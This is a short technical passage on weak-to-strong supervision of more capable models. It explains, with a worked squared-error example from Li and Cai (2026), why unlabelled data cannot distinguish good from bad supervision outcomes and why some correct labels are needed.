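Even a well-tested trend between models would need to be checked against some correct answers where people supervise more capable systems. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple class of students by constructing two situations in which the supervisor gives the same labels and the student makes the same predictions. Training on the labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in the first situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the second. The ceiling's error is 1 in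 both, so PGR is −0.44 in the first and 0.29 in the second. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them, but a limited number of correct labels is. EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion after its experimental results varied so much between datasets that it saw a need for some check more reliable than ordinary human supervision.
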